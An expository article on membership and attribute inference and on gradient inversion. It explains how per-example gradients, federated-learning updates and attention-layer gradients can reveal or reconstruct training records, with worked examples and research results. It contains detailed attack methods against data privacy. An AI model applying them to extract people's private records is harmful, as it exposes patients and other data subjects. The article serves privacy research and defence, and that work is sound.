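# What Gradients Reveal: Membership and Attribute Inference from Neural Network Training

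## Gradients, training data and what an inference attack tries to learn

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on the records of patients who all have the same disease, perhaps to work out the right dose of a drug. The records stay inside the hospital, and the network contains no list of names. But anyone who can show that a particular person's record was in the training data has learned that person's diagnosis. Deciding whether a known record was in a model's training data is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the problem to neural networks and gave an example like this one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists membership inference among the main privacy attacks on machine learning and gives the similar case of a medical study of patients with a rare disease.

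A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time, and each change depends on the particular records used to compute it. Someone who sees the changes, or only the final parameters, can sometimes infer facts about those records.

### From a record to a change in the parameters

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on an example. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss on a patient is about 0.1 if the network gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

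The training program then computes how the loss on that one example would respond to a small change in each parameter. The result is the per-example gradient, a list of numbers with one entry for each parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. The gradient depends on the record, its label and the current parameters, so the same patient produces different gradients early and late in training.

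Programs rarely take a step for one example alone. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, they draw a small random batch of examples, average the per-example gradients and move once:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step, and the resulting change in the parameters is the update. Suppose that in a batch of four patients, the gradients for a single parameter are 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Their average is 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.02. An observer who sees this change and knows the learning rate can recover the average but not the four individual gradients. Averaging protects the patients less than this one parameter suggests, because a network may have millions of parameters and the same four patients contribute to the average for each one.

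An epoch is one pass through all the training data. Image classifiers commonly train for tens or hundreds of epochs, so each record contributes to many updates.

Several data holders can also train one network together without pooling their records, which is called federated learning. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training cycle. A central server sends the current parameters to the participants, or clients, which may be a few hospitals or many phones. Each client trains on its own data and sends back its new parameters, but never the raw records. The server combines these parameters into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats.

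### What an observer can see

How much an attacker can infer depends partly on where the attacker stands.

| What the observer sees | Who might be in that position |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | A customer who sends queries to a hosted model |
| The finished parameters | Anyone with a copy of the model, for instance on their own device |
| Several snapshots, meaning copies from different moments | Someone who holds a model before and after further training, or a client in federated learning |
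| One client's updates | The server in federated learning |
| The average gradient of every step | An insider in the training system, or the imagined attacker in privacy proofs |

Researchers call the first position black-box access and the second white-box access. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a systematic survey of these attacks, adds a grey-box range between them, where the attacker knows, for example, the network's architecture or the public model its owner started from.

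An attacker with white-box access to a model's parameters can compute the gradient of any candidate record whose label they know, even if they saw nothing of the training. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) built an attack that uses these gradients. They also compared attackers in different positions in federated learning, using an image classifier and a test on which guessing scores 50%. A client that saw only the combined model reached 72.2% accuracy, and a server that saw each client's updates reached 79.2%.

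More access does not always give an attacker much more information. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) compared attackers who saw every intermediate model with attackers who saw only the last one, and found that the last model alone was almost as useful. The networks were trained with deliberately added noise, and the attackers chose the example whose presence they had to detect, so the result does not contradict the federated one. But it is a reason not to assume that keeping the intermediate models secret makes a model's owner safe.

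### Members, attributes and properties

Salem and colleagues define membership inference as a game, following earlier work. A referee draws a training set from some population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. The referee then gives the attacker a record from the training set (a member) if the coin lands heads, or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member) if it lands tails. The attacker looks at the record and the model and guesses how the coin landed. The usual score, called the advantage, is twice the success rate minus one, so blind guessing, which is right half the time, scores 0, and an attacker who is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

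The game measures the risk to an average person when the record is picked at random, and the worst-case risk when the attacker picks it, because an attacker will choose an outlier that the network could hardly get right without having trained on it.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and tries to learn the rest. For example, the attacker may know a patient's age, ward and treatment and want to learn the HIV test result. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a characteristic of a batch or a whole dataset that is not itself an input to the model, such as the proportion of patients behind an update who belong to one ethnic group. Similarly, a malware classifier may reveal something about the testing environment that produced its training data.

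Inferring something private about a person from a model does not always mean that the model has leaked its training data. Shokri and colleagues imagine a model that has learned a strong link between visible traits and a genetic disposition to a disease. Anyone could use it to guess at a stranger's genes, even if that stranger never gave anyone their data. The model has learned a fact about the population, as useful models do. Nasr and colleagues, in their 2018 work on federated learning, therefore count as leakage only what an attacker could not have learned from another model trained on different data from the same population.

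Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, showed how an attack's accuracy can seem to show a serious leak when it is reported without baselines. They tried to infer race in a set of US census records. Always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time. Imputation, which fills in missing values using statistical patterns in similar data and doesn't use the model, reached 82%. The best attack that queried the model reached 83%, and most of its success came from the imputation built into it.

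If a model teaches an attacker a new pattern about a population, the attacker's guesses can harm people whether or not they were in the training data. Refusing to take part only protects a person from the added risk of having their own record in the data, so a test on individual records has to isolate that risk.

### Scoring an attack

Most attacks score each candidate record and label as training members those that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members an attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members.

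Suppose an attack correctly flags 75% of members and wrongly flags 25% of non-members. Tested on equal numbers of each, it is right 75% of the time. Suppose it is then used on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the hospital's training data. It flags 75 of the 100 members and 2,475 of the other 9,900 people, so only 75 of the 2,550 people flagged, or about 3%, are members. Flagged people are more likely than others to be patients, but nobody could infer a diagnosis from the result.

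The share of accusations that are right is the attack's precision. If p is the share of members among the candidates, the general formula is:

precision = p × true-positive rate ÷ (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

With 1 member in 100, a precision of 95% requires a true-positive rate about 1,900 times the false-positive rate. To reach that precision, even an attack that finds every member can wrongly flag at most about 0.05% of non-members. With 1 member in 10, the required ratio drops to 171, still far higher than the attack in the example achieves.

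Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can show with confidence that a particular person's data was in the training set.

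They found the same problem in a real attack, which guesses that records with a low loss are members. Against a classifier of small photographs, it was 60% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Its above-chance accuracy came from recognising non-members. AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, has the same weakness, because more than half of its value can come from false-positive rates that no attacker would accept.

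Low false-positive rates are hard to achieve because the attacker doesn't know which records the target model was trained on and has to set the threshold using other models. These are usually reference models, also called shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how members and non-members behave. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested this with 256 shadow models and LiRA, an attack that compares how likely the target's output would be with and without the record in its training data. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% against photograph classifiers trained with standard measures against overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training examples). Precision against these classifiers was 91% when 1 in 10 records was a member and 67% when 1 in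 100 was, and it varied widely between target models. Precision stayed high at both base rates against badly overfitted models, so it depends on how the target was trained as well as on the attack.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, go further and call these attacks a weak threat under realistic conditions. They require at least 95% precision when 1 candidate in 10 is a member, because lower precision lets the accused person plausibly deny membership. They add that an attacker with only partial details cannot be sure that the matching record belongs to the target. These requirements are fair if the attacker wants proof, but an insurer or employer may act on much less, and the paper's authors accept that moderate precision can still pick out people for further investigation. The review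 also covers only attacks on model outputs, so it does not show how well an attacker with gradients would do.

A canary is a record that a tester inserts into the training data to see whether training reveals it. The tester knows the right answer, so they can check the result. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome. The limit is a factor of e to the power epsilon, apart from a small allowance called delta. DP-SGD is the variant of SGD that trains networks with this guarantee.

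### Where the idea came from

The first attacks of this kind targeted mixed DNA samples rather than neural networks. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) tested whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture of many people's. At each of hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter, they checked whether the person was closer to the mixture or to a reference population of similar ancestry. Suppose the person carries only variant A at one position, so its frequency in their DNA is 1, while it is 0.50 in the reference population and 0.51 in the mixture. The person is then 0.01 closer to the mixture. That difference is too small to show anything on its own, but such differences add up over half a million positions, and the method could detect people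 who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

This was worrying for medical research, where studies routinely published variant frequencies for groups of patients with one disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by tightly restricting access to these statistics in the studies they funded.

In 2015 Dwork, Smith and colleagues showed in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* that publishing inexact averages does not necessarily hide who is in a dataset. Their attacker multiplies each of the target's attributes by the published average for that attribute and adds up the products. The attacker then does the same for one random person from the population, and accuses the target of being in the dataset if the target's total is larger by a set margin. The attack can trace someone in the dataset even from rough averages if the number of published attributes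 is on the order of the square of the number of people in the dataset, times a factor that grows as the attacker demands fewer false accusations.

An SGD update is also a published list of averages, one per parameter. For a batch of 100 people, the square of the batch size is 10,000, and even a small network has more parameters than that. The theorem does not directly apply, because it assumes that attributes vary independently and the entries of a gradient generally do not. Still, it gives a good reason to doubt that averaging alone protects anyone in a batch.

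Shokri and colleagues extended the question to trained models. They built shadow models and trained a classifier to tell, from a model's outputs, whether a record was in its training data. Median accuracy was 94% on models trained by Google's commercial service and 74% on models trained by Amazon's, each using 10,000 shopping records. On hospital discharge records from Texas it was above 70%. These accuracies were measured on equal numbers of members and non-members, so they overstate what an attacker could do in a large population with few members. They are still striking because the attacker had only the models' outputs, without their parameters or gradients.

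## How one example shapes its own gradient

In a fully connected layer, the gradient of a single example contains a scaled copy of the layer's input, which can be recovered with one division. Averaging gradients over a batch blurs this copy, but often less than one would expect from the batch size.

### The error signal times the input

A fully connected layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W and adds a list of biases b. Each output z_j has its own row of weights and its own bias:

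z_j = W_j1 × x_1 + W_j2 × x_2 + … + b_j

The weights and biases are the layer's parameters, and they affect the loss only through the outputs. Let δ_j be the rate at which the loss changes as z_j changes, which researchers call the error signal. If the weight W_jk rises by a tiny amount, z_j rises by x_k times that amount. If the bias b_j rises by a tiny amount, z_j rises by the same amount. The chain rule of calculus then gives both gradients:

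gradient for the weight W_jk = δ_j × x_k

gradient for the bias b_j = δ_j

The weight gradient is therefore an outer product, in which each row is the input x multiplied by a different error signal. Dividing a row by the matching bias gradient cancels the error signal and leaves x, provided the signal is not zero. An observer can do this without knowing the label or anything about the rest of the network. Phong and colleagues described this method in early work on the privacy of deep learning.

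The error signal takes a simple form at the last layer of a classifier. The outputs there are scores, one for each class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. With the usual loss for classifiers, called cross-entropy, the error signal is the predicted probabilities minus the true label:

δ_j = p_j − y_j

Here p_j is the probability the network gives to class j, and y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

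Take a network with a single layer, two inputs and two classes, and set all its weights and biases to zero. Give it a record with the input (2, 1) that belongs to class 1. Both scores are 0, so both probabilities are 0.5, and the error signal is (0.5 − 1, 0.5 − 0) = (−0.5, 0.5). The gradient is:

| | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
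| Class 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, −1 divided by −0.5 is 2, and −0.5 divided by −0.5 is 1. The second row gives the same answer, (2, 1).

The gradient can also reveal the label. A probability is always below 1, so the error signal is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *CENSOR* that an attacker can often find the label without the biases. The second-to-last layer usually ends in a function that never outputs negative numbers, so the only negative row of the last layer's weight gradient belongs to the correct class.

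Deeper in a network, a layer's input is a set of features that earlier layers computed from the record, so division returns those features instead of the record. The same reasoning covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that convolutional gradients also combine the error signal with the layer's features, so an observer can still infer something about the private data.

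### What averaging hides and what it leaves

Now add a second record to the batch, with the input (0, 3) and class 2. Its error signal is (0.5, −0.5), so its own weight gradient has the rows (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5). The average gradient of the two records is:

| | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The bias gradients cancel, so the division fails with a zero denominator. But the weight gradient is not zero. Its first row is a quarter of (0, 3) − (2, 1), so an observer can still see the direction in which the two records differ.

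An observer who already has the first record, (2, 1), can recover the second one completely. They double the average gradient to get the sum, then compute the first record's gradient and subtract it. This leaves (0, 1.5) in the row for class 1 and a bias gradient of 0.5. Dividing the row by the bias gradient gives the second record, (0, 3).

If both records belonged to class 1, their error signals would be equal and the biases would not cancel. Division would then return (1, 2), the average of the two inputs. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gives the general rule that whenever the division is possible, the result is a mix of the inputs whose coefficients add up to 1. Some coefficients can be negative, because error signals differ in sign, so the mix may not look like a plausible record. *Gradient Inversion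 through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros, 2026) uses constraints of this kind to improve reconstruction. The attacker does not need the exact batch size, since a moderate overestimate generally left the quality as good or better.

### Unmixing a batch

A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, each with its own row in the gradient, and every row is a different mix of the same inputs. Many networks also use ReLU, a function that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron outputs zero for a record, the record's error signal at that neuron is also zero, so the record adds nothing to that row. So if only one record in a batch of 100 activates a neuron, division recovers that record without interference from the other 99.

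Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi turned this into an attack that recovers records from a batch over repeated passes. The attacker divides each row of the first layer's gradient by its bias gradient, which produces one candidate record per neuron. Most candidates are mixtures of records, so the attacker tests each one by running it through their own copy of the network. Only a real record paired with the right label reproduces the observed bias gradient. The attacker then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed records. Some neurons that two records had activated now have only one record left in their gradient, so the attacker can recover more records in the next pass.

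The attack works because some neurons respond only to unusual records, which the attacker therefore recovers first. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, these were often unusually dark pictures. If each neuron instead responded to a random half of the records, the chance that exactly one of 100 records activated a given neuron would be about 1 in 10^28, and the attack would have almost no chance of starting. In one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes before stalling at 61.

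The table gives the share of records the attack recovered when the server followed the rules and only looked at the gradient. The network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
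| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These results are for a single gradient from a network with random starting weights. The sharp drop at larger batches also depends on the server being honest. When the server adjusted the biases before sending out the model so that few records activated each neuron, the attack recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred records on many of the datasets.

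Another approach uses all the rows at once. The weight gradient of a batch is a sum of outer products, one for each record. With 20 records, every row of a 1,000-row table is a mix of the same 20 inputs, so the table has rank at most 20. Standard matrix methods can find 20 lists of numbers that generate every row, but those lists are usually mixes of the inputs too. With ReLU, about half the entries in the true table of error signals are exactly zero. A wrong unmixing produces hardly any zeros, so the attacker searches for the unmixing with the most zeros.

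The first attack of this type, SPEAR, recovered batches of up to about 25 images exactly, but its running time grew exponentially with batch size. *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced SPEAR's random search with a faster optimisation method. On CIFAR-10 images and a layer of 1,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 65 almost perfectly, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150, and either 7% or 77% of batches of 210, depending on the optimiser. A wider layer gives the attacker more equations about the same inputs, so a larger model can leak more.

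### Words in an embedding layer

A network that processes text breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a row is the same as giving a fully connected layer an input that is 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is the error signal times this input, so its rows are zero for tokens that did not occur in the text.

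Melis and colleagues pointed out that the non-zero rows therefore list the words in a batch. To check whether a known text was in another participant's training data, they tested whether all its words appeared in the list for a single batch. The test never missed a text that was there, but larger batches produced more false alarms. On health-related reviews, the share of flagged texts that were in the data fell from 92% with batches of 32 to 62% with batches of 512. On records of places that people had visited, where each place takes the role of a word, it fell from 99% with batches of 100 to 62% with batches of 2,000. The list also doesn't show word order or which words belong to the same text.

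This shortcut fails in models with tied embeddings, which use one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them. Examples are GPT-2, Gemma and some Llama models. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model predicts the next token, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so the error signal is non-zero for nearly every row of the matrix.

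The words are harder to find in these models, but an attacker can still narrow them down. Among the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients in GPT-2, Shrikanth and colleagues found 875 of the 906 tokens in the batch, along with thousands of wrong candidates. In Pythia, a family of open models with separate matrices, the simple list contained 866 of 921 tokens and no wrong ones.

### Tokens in an attention layer

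Attention layers are the central part of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They combine information from different tokens in a text. Each one contains three fully connected maps, called query, key and value, so their gradients are also sums of outer products.

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) recovers whole batches of text from their gradients. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden dimension. If the batch contains fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, the gradient of the first query map spans only a small subspace of all possible vectors, and every token in the batch lies inside it. In three dimensions, two tokens would span a plane, and the vector for an unrelated third token would almost certainly point out of that plane. The attacker can therefore test every token in the vocabulary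 and discard those that lie outside the subspace.

This leaves a set of possible tokens for each position but no sentences, which the attacker finds using the gradient of the second attention layer. In a model that predicts the next word, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can therefore build a sentence one token at a time and keep only the beginnings that pass the same test. In one batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens, the first test reduced GPT-2's roughly 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and adding the second-layer test left exactly the 32 correct ones.

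The limit depends on the number of tokens and the size of the model. On GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the attack recovered 98% of the words in film reviews in batches of 32, but only 3% in batches of 64. On LLaMA-2 7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, it recovered at least 98% of the words even in batches of 128. It did worse on BERT, recovering between 37% and 74% in batches of eight, because every token in BERT depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker cannot build sentences step by step.

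Shrikanth and colleagues tried to get past this limit. Their attacker is an ordinary client instead of the server. The client compares two successive versions of the shared model, works out the average gradient of all clients and subtracts its own share. It then generates likely sentences and keeps those whose gradients fit the average at one consistent scale. As in the attack on images, it subtracts the gradient of each confirmed sentence and searches again.

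One test used a batch of 128 short film-review sentences, which had more than twice as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. Recovery falls towards zero as the batch grows further. Longer texts also caused errors. When they ran to 96 tokens, only two-thirds of the accepted sentences were genuine. The method works best on one type of transformer, which includes Pythia and GPT-J, and is less precise on others.

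In the same experiments, DAGER recovered no sentence exactly, even in batches below its token limit. DAGER's own paper reports near-perfect scores, but the two papers tested the attack on different models, so neither result shows how it would perform on a new one.

Fine-tuning often uses LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added matrices and so leaves far fewer gradients to observe. An attacker can still recover much of the text from them. The attack in *MineGrad* (2026) recovered between 98% and nearly 100% of tokens from LoRA gradients with batches of eight, and between 42% and 52% with batches of 64.

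### Reconstruction by matching gradients

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, so an attacker cannot simply divide one gradient by another to get the picture. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues introduced a more general method. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe how it works. The attacker starts with a random picture and label, computes the gradient they would produce and compares it with the observed gradient. They then adjust the picture a little to bring the two gradients closer, and repeat. Formally, the attacker looks for the input x′ and label y′ that minimise

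distance(gradient of the loss on (x′, y′), observed gradient)

A network may have millions of gradient entries, each giving the attacker an equation, while a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 unknown values. This makes the method seem promising, but the equations are not simple, and the search can end on a picture that produces nearly the same gradient and looks nothing like the original.

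Zhu and colleagues accurately recovered images from batches of up to eight. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *RecUP-FL* that the first attacks worked only on shallow networks and low-resolution images. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues extended the method to deeper networks and larger photographs. They compared the directions of the two gradients instead of their sizes, and favored smooth images because natural images rarely change sharply from one pixel to the next.

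By 2024 the usual view was that reconstruction worked only under narrow conditions. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues wrote in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (2024) that these attacks need strong assumptions and do not generalise to large batches. Attacks on fully connected layers and on text have since contradicted that view, but for modern image models it has held up better than the early demonstrations suggested.

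Valadi and colleagues tested gradient matching on recent image classifiers and, for the first time, on object detectors. They gave the attacker the correct labels and a stronger method than earlier ones, but still concluded that reconstruction is improbable in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even from a batch of one. All three detectors resisted the attack when clients trained them in the usual way, but YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable when clients trained it in inference mode, where its normalisation layers use stored averages instead of those of the current batch.

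Their conclusion covers only attackers who match gradients without tampering with the model or using a generative model trained on similar images. An attacker with such a generative model can do considerably better. Their experiments also used only images, so the result offers little reassurance to a hospital training on tables of patient records, because tabular data can go straight into a fully connected layer, where the exact attacks apply.

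Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's data protection authority found that the shared weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the providers did not extend the project.

### Several local steps

An attack is easiest when the attacker sees a single gradient, but in practice clients often train for several steps before they send anything. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi et al., 2024), a survey of privacy in federated learning, calls this setting FedAvg and distinguishes it from FedSGD, in which a client sends the gradient of one batch. With FedAvg, the server sees only the model at the start and end of the client's training.

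Gradient matching takes more computation with each local training step the client runs, because the attacker has to simulate all of them on the guessed data. The method in *NL-SME* (2025) avoids this simulation and needs only two gradient computations each time it adjusts the guess.

Extra steps do less to protect the input of a first layer. The record stays the same as the weights change, so each step adds another multiple of the same input to the weights. If we train on the record (2, 1) from the first example for ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights for class 1 rise by 0.410 and 0.205 in total, and the bias rises by 0.205. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change still gives (2, 1). With many records, the total change is still a mix of the same inputs, so its rank does not grow.

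Experiments support this reasoning. DAGER recovered 95% of the words in batches of 16 after ten epochs of local training on GPT-2, and 84% when the learning rate was five times higher. SPEAR++ recovered 92% of batches of 150 images after 15 local epochs, though it used a looser standard of accuracy than in its single-step tests. Shrikanth and colleagues tried 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates and recovered the same amount of text each time.

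### Why the gradient shrinks

The error signal at the output is the predicted probability minus the label, so it shrinks as the network learns the example. In the ten steps above, the probability of the correct class rises from 0.5 to 0.92, and the size of the error signal falls from 0.5 to 0.08. The weight gradient shrinks in the same proportion because the input has not changed.

For a single example without added noise, a small error signal does not change the result of the division, because a small multiple of (2, 1) divided by an equally small bias gradient is still (2, 1). In a batch, examples with larger error signals dominate the result. Suppose a batch contains two records of class 1. The network has learned the first, (2, 1), so its error signal for class 1 is only −0.01. The second, (0, 3), has not been learned and has an error signal of −0.5. Dividing the batch's weight gradient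 for class 1 by its bias gradient gives about (0.04, 2.96), which is almost exactly the second record. A batch gradient therefore mostly reflects what the network still gets wrong, and unusual or mislabelled examples can stay visible in it long after typical ones have faded.

This helps to explain why, as Zhang and colleagues observed, reconstruction from gradients is mainly a threat in the first few epochs of training. The attack on attention layers is less sensitive to how long the model has trained, because it tests the direction of a token, not the size of its gradient. DAGER recovered 98% of the words in batches of 32 from a GPT-2 model, and 96% after the model had trained for two epochs on similar text.

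Training usually stops when the average gradient is close to zero, but the gradients of individual examples can still be large if they cancel out, as the bias gradients did in the batch of two. On a finished model, an unusually small gradient for a candidate example can be a sign that it was in the training data.

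## Detecting one example in a single update

Most of the attacks in the previous section fail once a batch holds a few hundred records, because the attacker has to recover data they have never seen. In membership inference, the attacker already has the record and its label, so if they know the current parameters, they can compute the record's gradient exactly. They only have to decide whether that gradient is part of the average.

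In a batch of 1,000, one example's gradient makes up a thousandth of the average, and the other 999 act as noise. The attacker can still find it because a gradient contains very many numbers, and each adds a little evidence, as half a million positions in the genome did in the 2008 attack on DNA mixtures.

### Why a member's gradient lines up with the update

Two random arrows on a sheet of paper can make any angle, but in a space with many dimensions they are almost always nearly at right angles. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For two random arrows in d dimensions, the cosine averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. In a million dimensions that is 0.001, or about 0.06 degrees from a right angle.

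If gradients behaved like random high-dimensional vectors, the average gradient of a batch would be nearly perpendicular to a non-member's gradient but not to a member's, because the average includes a scaled-down copy of the member's gradient.

To see how large the difference is, take idealised gradients whose d entries are independent, average zero and have a variance of 1. An attacker who sees the update and knows the learning rate can recover the average gradient of the batch, u. The attacker then computes the dot product of u with the candidate's gradient g:

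score = g_1 × u_1 + g_2 × u_2 + … + g_d × u_d

Suppose first that the candidate is a non-member. Each entry of u is the average of n independent numbers with variance 1, so its variance is 1/n. Each product in the score then has mean zero and variance 1/n. The score is the sum of d such products, so it has mean zero, variance d/n and standard deviation √(d/n).

If the candidate is a member, u contains g/n, which adds (g_1² + … + g_d²)/n to the score. Each square averages 1, so the addition is about d/n. The other n − 1 gradients produce almost the same noise as before. The gap between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, is therefore:

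separation = (d/n) ÷ √(d/n) = √(d/n)

With d = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000, non-members score around 0 and members around 1,000, and both typically vary by about 32. The two groups are about 32 standard deviations apart, so an attacker would essentially never confuse them. The member's gradient is 88.2 degrees from the average instead of 90, and this 1.8-degree difference is also about 32 times the typical variation.

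The result depends on d being the number of directions in which gradients really vary, which can be far below the number of parameters. If the gradients in this example varied in only 100 directions, the separation would fall to about 0.3. The share of members that the attacker can find at a given false-positive rate follows from the separation, provided the scores have a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

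true-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + separation)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table gives the formula's results for a batch of 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Directions in which gradients vary | Separation (standard deviations) | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.8% |
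| 4,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 9,000 | 3 | 46% |
| 25,000 | 5 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | practically all |

The attack goes from nearly useless to nearly perfect as the number of directions rises from one per record to 25 per record.

### Common directions and faint ones

Unlike the idealised gradients, real ones often share a direction, especially early in training, when most records push the parameters the same way. The update then lines up with almost every record's gradient, whether or not that record was in the batch. An attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradients of other records from the same population and subtracting that average from both g and u.

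Real gradients also vary far more in some directions than in others. In classifiers, much of the gradient tends to lie in a handful of directions, roughly as many as there are classes. If λ_j is the variance along direction j, the dot product works as though the gradients had this many equal directions:

effective directions = (λ_1 + … + λ_d)² ÷ (λ_1² + … + λ_d²)

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and its gradients have variance 1 in 100 directions and 0.0001 in all the others. The 100 high-variance directions mask the rest, so the formula gives only about 400 effective directions, and the separation for a batch of 1,000 is only 0.6.

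The attacker can do much better by first dividing the component in each direction by that direction's standard deviation. All million directions then count equally, and the separation is 32 again. Almost all the evidence in this example lies in directions where the gradient hardly varies, and a simple dot product fails to use it.

To use the faint directions, however, the attacker has to identify them and know how much gradients vary along them. That information is in the covariance matrix, which for this model has a million rows and columns. An attacker who estimates the matrix from 10,000 sample gradients learns about variation in fewer than 10,000 independent directions and nothing about variation outside their span.

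### Cosine and gradient-difference attacks

In *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models*, Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023) used the right angles between gradients directly, without estimating a covariance matrix. Their attacker watches the messages between the server and one client, changes nothing and has none of the client's data. Earlier gradient attacks on federated learning, such as that of Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, needed some known members to train on.

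The attacks depend on an empirical finding about large image classifiers: the gradients of different examples behave like independent random vectors with no preferred direction when the parameters are close to ones that perform well on new images. In one test, the researchers took an AlexNet image classifier after 250 epochs of training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the cosine between the gradients of two members, two non-members, and one of each. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the attack paper, present all three sets of measurements as typical examples of gradients at right angles.

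The cosine attack computes the candidate's gradient on the model the server sent out, then takes the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the update the client sent back. Bai and colleagues report that the cosines of members and non-members each follow a roughly normal distribution, with different averages. The attacker sets a threshold using records known to be non-members and labels any candidate whose cosine is above it a member.

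The gradient-difference attack subtracts the candidate's gradient from the update and checks whether the update gets shorter. Suppose a client's three records have the gradients (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 0). The update is their sum, (3, 2, 4, 0), which has a squared length of 9 + 4 + 16 = 29. Subtracting the first record's gradient leaves (0, 2, 4, 0), with a squared length of 20. Subtracting a non-member's gradient of (0, 0, 0, 2) gives (3, 2, 4, −2), with a squared length of 33.

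The two attacks use the same information. For a sum of gradients S, the change in squared length is:

|S|² − |S − g|² = 2 × (g · S) − |g|²

This is the dot product minus a correction for the length of the candidate's gradient. For the idealised gradients, it is proportional to the log-likelihood ratio, so no test can do better on them.

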